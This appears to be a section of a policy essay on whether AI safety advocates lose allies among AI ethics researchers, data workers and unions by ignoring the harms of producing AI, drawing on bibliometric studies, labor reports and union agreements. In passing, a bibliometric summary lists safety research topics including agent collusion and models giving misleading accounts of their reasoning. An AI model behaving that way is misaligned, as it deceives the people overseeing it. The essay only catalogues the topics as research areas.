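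*Whose Safety?* (2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, makes the general form of this criticism. It draws on Sylvia Wynter, a Black studies theorist who argued that modern Western thought takes the well-off white man to stand for all of humanity. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety does the same when it defines its scope, counting some people's harm as catastrophe and other people's as mere bias. Their subject is racism, but they also mention ecological crises among the harms that AI safety treats as less significant. The argument applies just as easily to data workers in poor countries.

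An AI safety advocate could answer that extinction would kill everyone, including data workers, so severity does determine which harms the field prioritizes. Silva and Oduro reply, in effect, that slavery and colonialism were catastrophes too, and that researchers who don't see this have a particular kind of victim in mind. Their evidence comes from the abstracts of research papers, which can show what safety researchers mention but not why. But the strategic objection, that AI safety loses allies by dismissing these harms, requires only that ethics researchers believe Silva and Oduro's explanation.

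Some AI ethics researchers also hear a ranking as a dismissal. Silva and Oduro quote Hinton ranking smarter machines above bias as a concern, but they omit his call to confront bias urgently. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that people minimize existing harms when they call hypothetical ones more important. An advocate who ranks production harms lower without belittling them may therefore still seem dismissive. Other advocates are less careful. Silva and Oduro also quote Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter."

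### How far apart the fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

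Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper counted as pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored anything in between. For example, a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75 and was mixed. Of the papers, 44.6 percent were pure safety, 45.9 percent pure ethics and 9.5 percent mixed. The study scored authors in the same way and mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers.

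Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of these collaborations took place within a single field, more than chance would produce. They also looked for the shortest chains of coauthors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and found that 88.1 percent of the chains pass through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people.

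That second finding is weaker evidence of a divide than it seems. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 5 percent still lay on 86.4 percent of the chains, because a few prolific people connect the rest in almost any network of coauthors. The fields are also closer to each other than the 83.1 percent suggests. A chain of coauthors connects 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs within five steps. Shuffled labels would give 21.5 percent, so there is some separation. But only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so ethics researchers are no closer to one another than to safety researchers. Half of the 4,564 authors also count as mixed, though a single stray keyword is enough to put someone in that group.

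The sorting also stretches the meaning of safety. Silva and Oduro compared their classification with Roytburg and Miller's and found that the ethics labels agreed closely, but the safety group included work on robustness and explainability. Someone who makes image recognition work in fog may have no opinion about extinction or data workers. The measured distance is therefore partly between ethics researchers and engineers who have never taken part in the argument.

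In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the topics of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers come from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone, so they collected the safety papers from an earlier review and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of the pair read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels from a list of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks.

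Ethics researchers were almost alone in studying unequal climate effects, the management of workers by algorithm, and the lack of ways to appeal automated decisions. Safety researchers were almost alone in studying self-improving systems, outsiders who tamper with a system's reward signals, collusion between AI agents, and models that give misleading accounts of their reasoning. Both fields studied how to make models understandable, unreliable benchmarks, deliberate misuse, the origins of training data, and weak governance. Their papers have also grown more alike in language, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this could be partly due to AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more similar.

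### How much AI ethics research concerns production harms

If the harms of producing AI carry special weight in AI ethics, we might expect a large literature on them. We can check this using the three studies, since each involved classifying such work.

| Study | Data labor in the ethics scheme | Environment in the ethics scheme | Either one in the safety scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords include "labor rights" but nothing on data annotation | "Environmental justice", but nothing on energy or water | No keyword |
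| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 16 labels for abuse of data workers | 35 labels, of which 14 for energy and carbon | None of 56 risks |
| Silva and Oduro | 58 of 4,226 papers, together with other labor topics | 33 papers, together with other effects on society | None of 19 topics |

Few AI ethics papers focus on labor or the environment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the label for biased automated decisions 843 times, more than 50 times as often as the label for abuse of data workers. They also found 59 ethics papers, about 3 percent of the total, that study the conditions of crowdwork and other labor as part of a remedy. In Silva and Oduro's larger collection, labor and the environment together are the main topic of about 2 percent of ethics papers.

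However, the number of papers on a topic is a poor measure of how much a field cares about it. Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, but this doesn't show that AI safety researchers are indifferent to catastrophe. They publish on what they can measure, and some of their work on catastrophic risk never goes to these conferences. Ethics researchers may likewise see data work as a telling injustice but spend their careers on fairness metrics, because data and grants for that work are easier to get.

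The counts still matter for strategy because most people in AI ethics work on bias and fairness. A safety organization that wants their cooperation would probably gain more by taking discrimination seriously than by issuing a statement on data center water. Silva and Oduro's own complaint is mainly about discrimination, which is a harm from how AI behaves rather than how it is produced. An organization could adopt every demand about production harms without addressing that complaint.

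### Four ways of handling the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways people deal with the tension. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, people refuse to discuss the disagreement, often saying they would rather get on with the technical work. In compartmentalized coexistence, the two sides share conferences and committees but pursue separate agendas. In critical bridging, they spell out where they disagree and look for specific problems to work on together.

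Publicly dismissing the harms of producing AI is a form of confrontation. A narrow scope that leaves these harms to other groups is a form of compartmentalized coexistence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that dividing the work this way can hold a coalition together, but they worry that nobody will handle problems that lie between the two fields, and that each side can mention the other's concerns for show without changing what it does.

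They recommend bridging, starting with problems that both fields already study. They don't test whether this improves relations, and their paper has no examples of people who moved from one approach to another with measurable results. They also admit that confrontation may be useful where compromise would make a rule ineffective. If their advice is right, it supports the wide scope less than it seems to, because data labor and energy aren't among the problems they found both fields studying. Safety and ethics researchers could begin with audits, benchmarks or the origins of training data and never reach production harms. Work on the origins of training data comes closest to those harms, because a company that must document where its data came from might also have to document who labeled it.

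### Whether the exclusion causes the distance

There are at least four other explanations for the distance between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, and each implies a different result if safety groups took up the harms of producing AI.

Many ethics researchers don't believe that AI will become capable enough to threaten humanity. If a language model only mimics text, people who warn that it might seize power are confused or are advertising the product. A safety group could campaign constantly for data workers and still seem confused to these researchers. One reader of an analysis of this dispute explained it politically, saying that critics see AI as an instrument of oppression and so dismiss a danger that threatens everyone equally. Another replied that the same critics would support action against nuclear war and extreme climate change. That reply is persuasive if it describes them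 correctly, because it suggests that they reject the claim about AI but don't object to worrying about extinction in general.

Doubts about AI's capabilities can't fully explain the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, though. If they did, the fields should have grown closer as AI systems became far more capable after 2023. Silva and Oduro, writing in 2026, are no gentler than earlier critics, and little of their argument depends on what AI can do. But one paper is weak evidence about a whole field.

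Another explanation is distrust of the people and money behind AI safety. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, has strongly influenced the field. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have argued that several ideologies popular in these circles descend from eugenics, and Silva and Oduro build on that argument. To someone who accepts it, a sudden interest in data workers would look like a disguise. But some of the distrust concerns AI safety's ties to AI companies, and addressing production harms could reduce it. A safety group that publicly criticized a leading laboratory over its data contractors would give evidence of its independence, though it would lose some access. In a 2023 online discussion among effective altruists, one participant similarly thought that sympathy with left-wing economic demands would do little to persuade people who think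 effective altruists are racist or authoritarian, but would help with people who worry about the movement's links to the industry.

The fields also use different methods, which could explain much of the distance between them even without a quarrel. Silva and Oduro found that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated measurements and 38 percent examine the inside of a model. About 10 percent of ethics papers use data from human participants, compared with 1 percent of safety papers. A researcher who traces circuits in a neural network has little reason to write a paper with one who interviews welfare claimants, even if they get on well, and adding production harms to a safety group's demands wouldn't change that.

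The fourth explanation is that the two fields compete for attention, money and influence. Ethics researchers often make this complaint. It overlaps with the strategic objection, because a safety advocate who calls production harms a distraction is openly competing for the same attention.

Neither bibliometric study can separate these causes. Roytburg and Miller suggest that two complaints lie behind the divide, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and that ethics researchers' recommendations are too vague for engineers to carry out, but they don't test either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding and differences between the communities may be the main causes of confrontation, and that they didn't study them. A survey could begin to separate the causes by asking ethics researchers why they avoid working with safety groups and whether they would cosign a proposal for model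 testing from a group that also backed data workers. Until then, the most reasonable guess is that not addressing production harms adds to a distrust that has other sources, and that addressing them would win over some of the people who worry about industry ties but few others.

### Whether talk of extinction took resources from present harms

In late 2023, an AI governance worker who leans toward the safety side examined whether that spring's surge of interest in extinction risk had set back work on present harms. The analysis used five kinds of evidence, each weak on its own.

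President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as catastrophic risks, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. At the Bletchley Park summit, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Unions and civil society groups complained in an open letter that the summit left out the people AI already affects.

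The analyst also used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how much interest in extinction risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organizations associated with present harms. For most of them, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. An increase of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with an increase of 0.4 for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, but a fall of 0.3 for copyright. It also went with a fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics" itself, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

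The third was Twitter followers, and prominent critics of AI gained them at least as fast during the surge as before it. The fourth was foundation funding. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The fifth was a comparison with environmentalism, but the analyst wasn't sure whether climate change had drawn attention away from older problems such as air pollution.

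The analyst concluded that attention to extinction risk probably hadn't taken resources from present harms so far. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments later found something similar for individual readers' concerns. But the search estimates depend on the assumption that no hidden factor influences interest in both extinction risk and present harms, which the analyst admits is false. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so the August 2023 awards may reflect earlier priorities. None of the search topics covered data work or energy.

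The data also stop before most of AI safety's growth as a research field. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers at ten conferences in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Ethics papers made up between 5 and 7 percent of all papers at the ten conferences in each year, but their share at the general conferences on machine learning and language processing fell to 4.2 percent in 2025. So AI safety has mostly grown alongside AI ethics, with some sign that it displaced ethics at the largest conferences.

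Influence is harder to measure than the number of papers, and AI ethics could keep its grants and its share of publications while losing influence over what companies have to test. Silva and Oduro point out that AI companies have adopted safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities that oblige a company to act. Nearly all of these capabilities involve weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The exceptions they found were in NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. The decision to drop bias and environmental impacts from the International AI Safety Report fits the same pattern. Ethics researchers who have seen this happen are unlikely to be reassured by figures on foundation grants.

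### What happened when safety advocates reached out

Participants in the 2023 discussion among effective altruists gave two conflicting accounts of relations with AI ethics. One had seen a great deal of hostility from ethics researchers toward safety researchers and almost none in return, and thought that some leading critics would never change their minds. This person considered it commendable to reach out to ethics researchers but advised colleagues to be prepared for attacks. Another participant attributed the imbalance to ethics researchers' anger at the AI safety community, which they believed had associated with the large laboratories and helped bring about the general-purpose models that were now doing harm.

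Some risk researchers had found willing partners in AI ethics. One who worked on catastrophic risk had written papers with Stephen Cave, who works on ethics and justice, and pointed to a new project on the global politics of AI that paired Haydn Belfield, from the risk side, with Kerry McInerney, from the ethics side. In this researcher's experience, people don't need to agree on philosophy to work on a specific project, but they do need to stop calling each other sinister or stupid in public. The researcher also met the opposite prejudice, from committed safety people who considered work on justice a waste of time.

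The pessimists were mostly thinking of a few famous critics and their Twitter posts, while the optimists were mostly thinking of colleagues they had met. One participant said there was no evidence that most attendees of the main AI ethics conference are hostile, and the pessimist quoted above conceded that the sample was probably biased. Both sides chose their own examples, and people whose collaboration went well are more likely to recommend it to others.

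More importantly for the objection, nobody described an offer that included production harms. None of the pessimists reported proposing a joint demand on data workers' pay and being refused. The successful projects grew out of shared research interests, and nothing suggests that safety researchers first had to take a position on water or wages. These accounts give some support to dropping public insults, but provide almost no evidence for or against widening the agenda.

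### What ethics researchers could add to safety policy

AI safety advocates want independent audits, liability for harm and rules that companies can't easily evade. Ethics researchers have worked on all of these for years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labeled 153 of the ethics papers as dealing with audits, 167 with documentation and standards, and 72 with redress and liability. Silva and Oduro found that 4.9 percent of ethics papers draw on evidence from audits, compared with 0.4 percent of safety papers. People who have tried to get a police force to disclose how it uses face recognition know a lot about how organizations obstruct inspectors, and an AI laboratory could use many of the same tactics.

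Ethics researchers also have closer links to the people AI affects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 290 ethics papers on involving these people in system design, an approach almost completely absent from AI safety. These contacts could help a safety group find witnesses for a hearing, or learn early that a proposed rule would miss the harm it is meant to prevent. Ethics researchers would plausibly also bring credibility with left-wing politicians and campaigners, given whom they work with, but none of these studies measures this.

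Losing ethics researchers' help would do real harm, but so far that harm is only assumed. The bibliometric studies count papers and coauthors and don't track legislation. Neither they nor the discussions of outreach identify a safety law that failed or was weakened because ethics researchers withheld their help. Legislators may well use a quarrel between experts as an excuse to wait, but that still has to be shown.

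Ethics researchers may also support safety advocates' proposals without liking the people who make them. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the technology industry, argued for its own reasons that the European Union's AI Act should cover general-purpose AI, the kind of system that worries safety advocates most. A participant in the effective altruists' discussion said the paper could almost have come from GovAI, a research center on the safety side. Safety advocates benefit from such support even if they have said nothing about data workers, but they would gain more from a partner who shared drafts, witnesses and contacts.

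## Effects on relations with unions and data workers

Unions can offer AI safety advocates members who vote and lobbyists whom legislators already know, which ethics researchers mostly can't. But data labelers, actors who fear digital copies of themselves, and electricians who wire data centers want different things from AI companies, and a demand that helps one group may take work away from another.

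### What data workers do

Most data workers are labelers. They mark what is in raw images, text, audio or video so that a machine can learn from the marks. Joan Kinyua did this work in Kenya for eight years and now leads the country's Data Labelers Association. In *Joan Kinyua on the Architecture of Invisibility in the AI Economy* (reamby, 2026), she explains how labelers mark pedestrians, traffic signs and obstacles in street footage to teach self-driving cars what to avoid. In *Versteckte Kosten von KI*, an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, she says she had always assumed the streets were American, but on her first visit to Germany, Berlin's yellow buses looked strangely familiar.

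Other workers rate the output of a finished model. In a typical task, the rater sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one. The developer trains a second program to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot until its replies score highly with that program. Companies use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make a chatbot helpful and to make it refuse requests such as one for a bomb recipe. In red-teaming, workers try to trick the model into giving the recipe anyway, so the developer can find its weak points.

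Moderators decide whether a post, an image or a chatbot's reply breaks the rules. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service unions, says in *The People Behind the Screens* that their work overlaps with labeling because they also train AI systems and check the systems' mistakes. It also reports that companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon outsource moderation to contractors like Accenture and Teleperformance, which concentrate the jobs in low-wage countries.

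Reliable figures on pay are scarce. In a letter quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, American legislators cited an estimated median of $1.77 an hour on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* gives $1.77 as the pay per task. At that rate, two-minute tasks would pay about $53 an hour, so the hourly figure is more likely to be right.

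Conditions are also poor in rich countries. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which organizes workers at Google's parent company, and two partners surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. They concluded that the problems seen in poorer countries are also widespread in the United States. Mixflow's *AI by the numbers*, a company blog and so a weak source, reports that 86 percent of respondents worried about meeting basic needs and a quarter relied on public assistance. The union has an interest in the result, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for American data workers in general.

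The damage to health is clearest among people who review violent or sexual material. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the European Union's workplace safety agency, lists anxiety, depression, sleep disorders and emotional exhaustion among the risks, and reports that symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress are frequent, particularly after repeated exposure. Many workers report that they get no psychological support and that employers dock their pay when they miss targets. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) describes similar harms from interviews with 113 labelers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. These interviews can establish that the harm happens and how, but not what share of data workers suffer it.

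### When making a model safe causes the harm

In 2023 TIME reported that Sama, a contractor that worked for OpenAI in Kenya, paid people as little as $1.32 an hour after tax, according to a summary in Stanford Social Innovation Review. They had to read and label tens of thousands of passages containing hate speech and detailed descriptions of murder, rape and child sex abuse. OpenAI needed the labels to train ChatGPT to recognize such text and keep it out of its replies.

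This case gives critics of AI safety their strongest argument. Advocates can usually say that production harms are for other specialists to address, but these workers were harmed while making a model safer. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the report on the American survey, describes data workers as the first line of defense against model failures. Advocates who ask companies for more filtering, red-teaming and human oversight are asking for more of this work. Critics can therefore argue that AI safety groups must concern themselves with the harm to the people who read the toxic text, just as a city council that orders asbestos removed from its schools must concern itself with the removal crew's health.

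Safety advocates can reply that they didn't hire the labelers. OpenAI wanted a product it could sell, and a chatbot that produced child abuse stories would have had few corporate customers. Keeping such text out of replies also prevents an ordinary harm that has little to do with human extinction, and AI ethics researchers had warned about hateful and biased text well before ChatGPT. If demanding a safer model makes someone responsible for the labelers, ethics researchers share the responsibility. This is a fair answer to the charge that AI safety is uniquely guilty, but it is weaker for researchers who work inside AI companies. It also doesn't cover red-teaming for weapons or training models to refuse dangerous requests, which AI safety advocates do want.

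A lot of data work has no connection with safety. Kinyua labeled street scenes. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that underpaid Kenyans also do the work behind sex chatbots. Dachwitz (2026) describes in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* a worker in Chile, Susana Opazo, who films her own housework so that developers can train robots on it. The argument from safety training therefore applies to some data workers but can't justify a general campaign about data work.

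The filter may well spare more people than it hurts, as advocates might also reply, since a small workforce reads the material and millions of users don't have to. But that doesn't explain the wage. The first of UNI Global Union's eight protocols for moderation, as given in *Tech Workers Rising*, calls for strict limits on how long anyone looks at harmful content, with blurring, grayscale and short excerpts to soften it. A company could get its labels from people working under those rules, at a higher price, so advocates can support both a safer model and decent treatment of the workers who help make it.

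A third reply is that models can increasingly rate and screen the output of other models, so the problem will shrink even if no one acts on it. UNI disagrees, arguing that AI still depends heavily on human labor and adds to the strain on moderators, who must pick out the most disturbing content. UNI represents people whose jobs are at stake, so it has an interest in doubting that machines can do them. But if the reply is correct, the harm will end because data workers lose their jobs, and few of them would be grateful to AI safety for that.

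In their letter on Mechanical Turk wages, the legislators warned that bad conditions put workers at risk and also risk making AI systems less accurate and more biased. This gives AI safety groups a reason to care about data work that follows from their own goals. A rater who has a few seconds for each reply, and who loses pay for falling behind, may sometimes guess, and the model is then trained on those guesses. If some of the replies concern nerve agents, poor labor conditions could make the safety training less reliable.

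The letter only asserts this, but researchers could test it cheaply. They could give several thousand chatbot replies, some of them dangerous, to raters working under different pay and time limits, and compare the ratings with those of unhurried experts. If rushed and badly paid raters missed more of the dangerous replies, safety advocates would have reason to demand better conditions even if no union had noticed their silence on the issue. Otherwise, the case for taking up data work would rest only on fairness and on gaining allies.

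The argument from safety training is strong enough that publicly dismissing data workers' conditions looks very bad. It also supports a specific demand for decent terms for the workers who make models safer. Whether AI safety loses any allies by staying silent depends on what data workers and unions want from the field.

### What data workers' organizations want

Data workers began to organize only recently. In *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge traces the African Content Moderators Union, formed in 2023, to conditions at Sama in Nairobi. Kinyua's association followed in 2025. In late November 2026, more than a hundred people joined the online launch of Data Workers United, which aims to connect such groups across countries. Dachwitz reports that it plans training and support for labor disputes over the next two years, and perhaps a world congress in the fall of 2027.

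Organizing is hard because data workers often work alone and sign nondisclosure agreements. At the launch, someone asked how to organize where no community exists yet. An experienced colleague from Venezuela advised people to break the isolation by talking to others and collecting information. IHRB reports that workers at contractors for TikTok and OpenAI have also described union suppression.

Data workers' demands mostly concern employment. In June 2026 several Kenyan groups, including the Data Labelers Association, took 11 demands to the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards. According to HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026), they asked for recognition as employees, pay for every hour worked, protection against unexplained account closures, and the right to bring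 disputes in the country where they work. They also asked for extra pay if companies use their personal data to train AI. The chair of the Africa Tech Workers Movement also called for mental health support, according to The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* (2026).

They got much of this on paper on June 12, when the conference adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on work through digital platforms, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the treaty covers data labeling and content moderation. Some of its protections, including the rights to bargain collectively and to have a safe working environment, apply to contractors as well as employees.

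Accounts of the ILO's treaty on platform work differ on wages, which matters to labelers because companies often class them as independent contractors. Human Rights Watch, which advised throughout the drafting, explains that countries must guarantee a minimum wage to employees but need only consider it for everyone else. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) presents the minimum wage as a protection for all platform workers. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. The United States voted against it and probably won't ratify it, although American companies would have to follow it when they use platform workers in a country that does.

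Data workers address these demands to governments, platforms and technology companies. Kinyua says she tells members of the German parliament to hold the big technology firms to account. She says recognition of the people behind AI is the most important step. She also thinks critics may be criticizing the wrong companies, since carmakers and medical AI create a lot of data work too. An AI safety group that has never mentioned data work is one of thousands of organizations that aren't helping.

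People who help data workers, on the other hand, earn their loyalty. In a contribution to Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that publishes data workers' accounts, one workers' group credits Mercy Mutemi of the legal campaign group Foxglove with teaching its members about their rights, and other supporters with mentoring them. These allies gave time and expertise over months. A safety group that only mentions data workers on its website shouldn't expect the same gratitude.

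The quarrel with AI ethics may also hinder an alliance with data workers, because a safety group would often have to go through ethics researchers who distrust it. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, which started Data Workers' Inquiry, is also behind Data Workers United, together with Superrr, a Berlin nonprofit that has supported works councils at TikTok and Meta. Data Workers United's funding comes from a philanthropy in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam. Dachwitz names no AI safety group among the founders or funders, although that doesn't rule out cooperation elsewhere.

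Any influence that data workers' groups have on laws about dangerous models would probably come through larger unions that adopt their cause. These include UNI and the Communications Workers of America, which helped produce the report on American data workers. The groups themselves are young and have few staff, and a labeler in Nairobi has no vote in Washington or Brussels. The ILO vote suggests that their cause can gather wide support among governments and unions, but on labor standards, where the ILO has a century of experience, rather than on model testing.

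### Unions that fear replacement or surveillance

Most unions have no data workers as members, and their first concern about AI is their members' jobs. In Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers technology and labor, says that many people in the labor movement see AI as the latest way for employers to automate jobs or monitor workers.

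These unions have won the most through bargaining. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, actors gained control over digital copies of themselves and a right to payment when studios use them. Writers won a rule that studios can't use generative AI to replace them or make them rewrite an AI script at the lower rate for rewrites. Writers can still use AI themselves if the company agrees. In Boston and other cities, union activists have slowed the arrival of driverless cars.

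Surveillance is a more widespread grievance. In testimony to a U.S. House committee, Steffens described an Amazon system that combines several data sources to track supposed threats to the business, including union organizing at its Whole Foods stores and the presence of local union branches. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) found that two-fifths of the union members it surveyed in 2025 said their contracts had terms on such tools. Members don't always know their contracts well, so the true share could be higher or lower. Some British unions want legal rights over the data that employers collect. Dencik, Brand and Murphy interviewed 15 of them for *What do data rights do for workers* (2024) and note that people have questioned how such rights fit with ordinary employment law.

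All of these complaints concern what AI does to people at work, so they are about behavior harms. A safety group that wanted these unions' help could back limits on surveillance or a right to human review of automated decisions without taking a position on data workers or power plants. Their aims already partly overlap, since Convention 193 obliges platforms to disclose automated decision-making and let a human review it, and AI safety advocates also want companies to open their systems to inspection.

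It is harder to say what the unions would want in return. Merchant doubts that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, would have a clear answer if asked what should happen with AI policy. One reason may be that the federation's members include both actors who fear AI and electricians who build data centers. Safety advocates can't easily trade support with an organization that hasn't decided what it wants, though it may be more willing to listen to them before it decides.

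Merchant also offers the most direct evidence on whether AI safety puts unions off. At a press conference in March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime ally of organized labor, warned that AI might threaten human survival. Merchant said the warning was "alienating among certain people on the labor left." Understanding AI links the problem to a dispute over how fast AI is progressing, similar to the one between safety advocates and many ethics researchers.

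Merchant is one journalist, and his remark concerns an unknown number of people. More importantly, it supports a different complaint from the strategic objection. He says talk of extinction puts these people off, and he doesn't mention silence about data workers. If he is right, a safety group could campaign regularly for labelers and still alienate these people whenever it explained why it exists.

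A union's refusal to cooperate would support the objection only if the union gave that silence as its reason. For example, it might decline to sign a letter on model testing because the group behind the letter had ignored data workers, or agree to sign once the group backed Convention 193. The Communications Workers of America and UNI are the unions to ask because they have worked on the subject. A few interviews with their policy staff would reveal more than any poll. Interviewers should let the staff explain what they dislike about AI safety before mentioning data work, because almost any union official who is asked about data workers first will agree that they deserve attention.

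The labor left also has an electoral reason to distrust AI safety advocates. In a March 2026 primary in North Carolina, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political action committee led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly. Left-wing politics can also put off people who worry about AI safety. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, went to a protest in Britain that the safety group Pause AI organized with the left-leaning Pull the Plug. He complained afterward that he didn't want to support what he saw as generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies.

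At least one union has still sided with AI safety advocates. In 2024, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, even though it wasn't a labor law.

### Unions that build data centers

The building trades have the clearest material interest in AI, and they stand to gain from its expansion. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) is a federation of 14 construction unions with more than 3 million workers in the United States and Canada. On March 11, 2026, it announced an agreement with OpenAI to support union careers and apprenticeships in building AI infrastructure. The two will also work together on "policy development" and permission for projects (NABTU, 2026).

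OpenAI committed $1.5 million over five years to the federation's training and recruitment program, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). That is $300,000 a year. The unions and their contractors already spend more than $2.5 billion a year on training, so OpenAI adds about $1 for every $8,300 they spend. That is too little to explain the unions' loyalty, which most likely comes from the work of building AI infrastructure.

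Data centers provide a great deal of work for union members. AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) cites a union official in Columbus, Ohio, who estimates that they take up at least 40 percent of his members' working hours, and a spokesman for electricians around Washington who puts the figure at 50 percent or more. A boilermakers' branch in Pennsylvania was assembling a class of more than 200 apprentices after recruiting none for four years. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union says it has members on over 90 percent of American data center projects, though this includes projects with only a few union pipefitters. Based on a survey of contractors, unionized workers probably make up only about a third of the construction labor.

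Another agreement followed in April, when NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026) set out terms for a data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan, which should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices. NABTU (2026) called this the first project labor agreement (a contract that fixes terms for everyone on a site) under its national memorandum with OpenAI. In August, Meta entered a national partnership with NABTU, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* (2026).

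On September 28, Nichols (2026) reported the launch of the American Infrastructure Alliance in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*. Its corporate backers are OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, the data center operator QTS, which Blackstone owns, and SoftBank. The unions include those of electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, ironworkers, insulators, and sheet metal and transportation workers. Nichols describes the budget only as "multimillion-dollar." The alliance is starting in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina, and is preparing for the 2027 state legislative sessions rather than the 2026 midterm elections.

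The alliance offers to help state officials write standards for data centers, and hopes that in return states won't pass moratoriums, which are temporary bans on building new ones. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, more bluntly describes the alliance's first job as stopping states from blocking data centers. In the alliance's own poll in Ohio, 67 percent had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18 percent a favorable one. The alliance says opinion reverses when data centers promise low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue, but a poll that describes only the promises favors that result.

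The building trades have shown that they can influence legislation. AP reports that they worked against a moratorium in Maine, which failed after a veto, and against ending a tax exemption in Virginia. In Pennsylvania, state senator Katie Muth has struggled to win fellow Democrats over to her bill to regulate data centers, because unions back a rival bill that she considers weaker. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' union, argues that a union boycott would achieve nothing because the data centers "would still be getting built." That may be true of a boycott, but the argument is less convincing for lobbying, since a union that can help defeat a moratorium could presumably also help pass one.

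Other unions oppose data centers. Messersmith-Glavin's *Everybody Hates Data Centers* describes how the union of graduate employees at the University of Michigan has joined local residents against a $1.25 billion data center that Los Alamos National Laboratory plans in Ypsilanti Township. The township is in the same county as Saline Township, where construction unions will build the campus for OpenAI. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* describes the split as one between blue-collar and white-collar workers, and Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* reports that the new alliance has exposed it.

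### Which demands would cost union support

A demand about data workers' pay should cause little trouble with the building trades. Higher wages for labelers wouldn't cancel a construction project, and the federation's members don't compete with labelers for jobs. A union leader would also find it hard to argue publicly that other workers should earn less. The Communications Workers of America and UNI would welcome the demand, and no union would have to give anything up for it. The AI companies would pay for the raises, and the safety group would spend its own time pressing for them.

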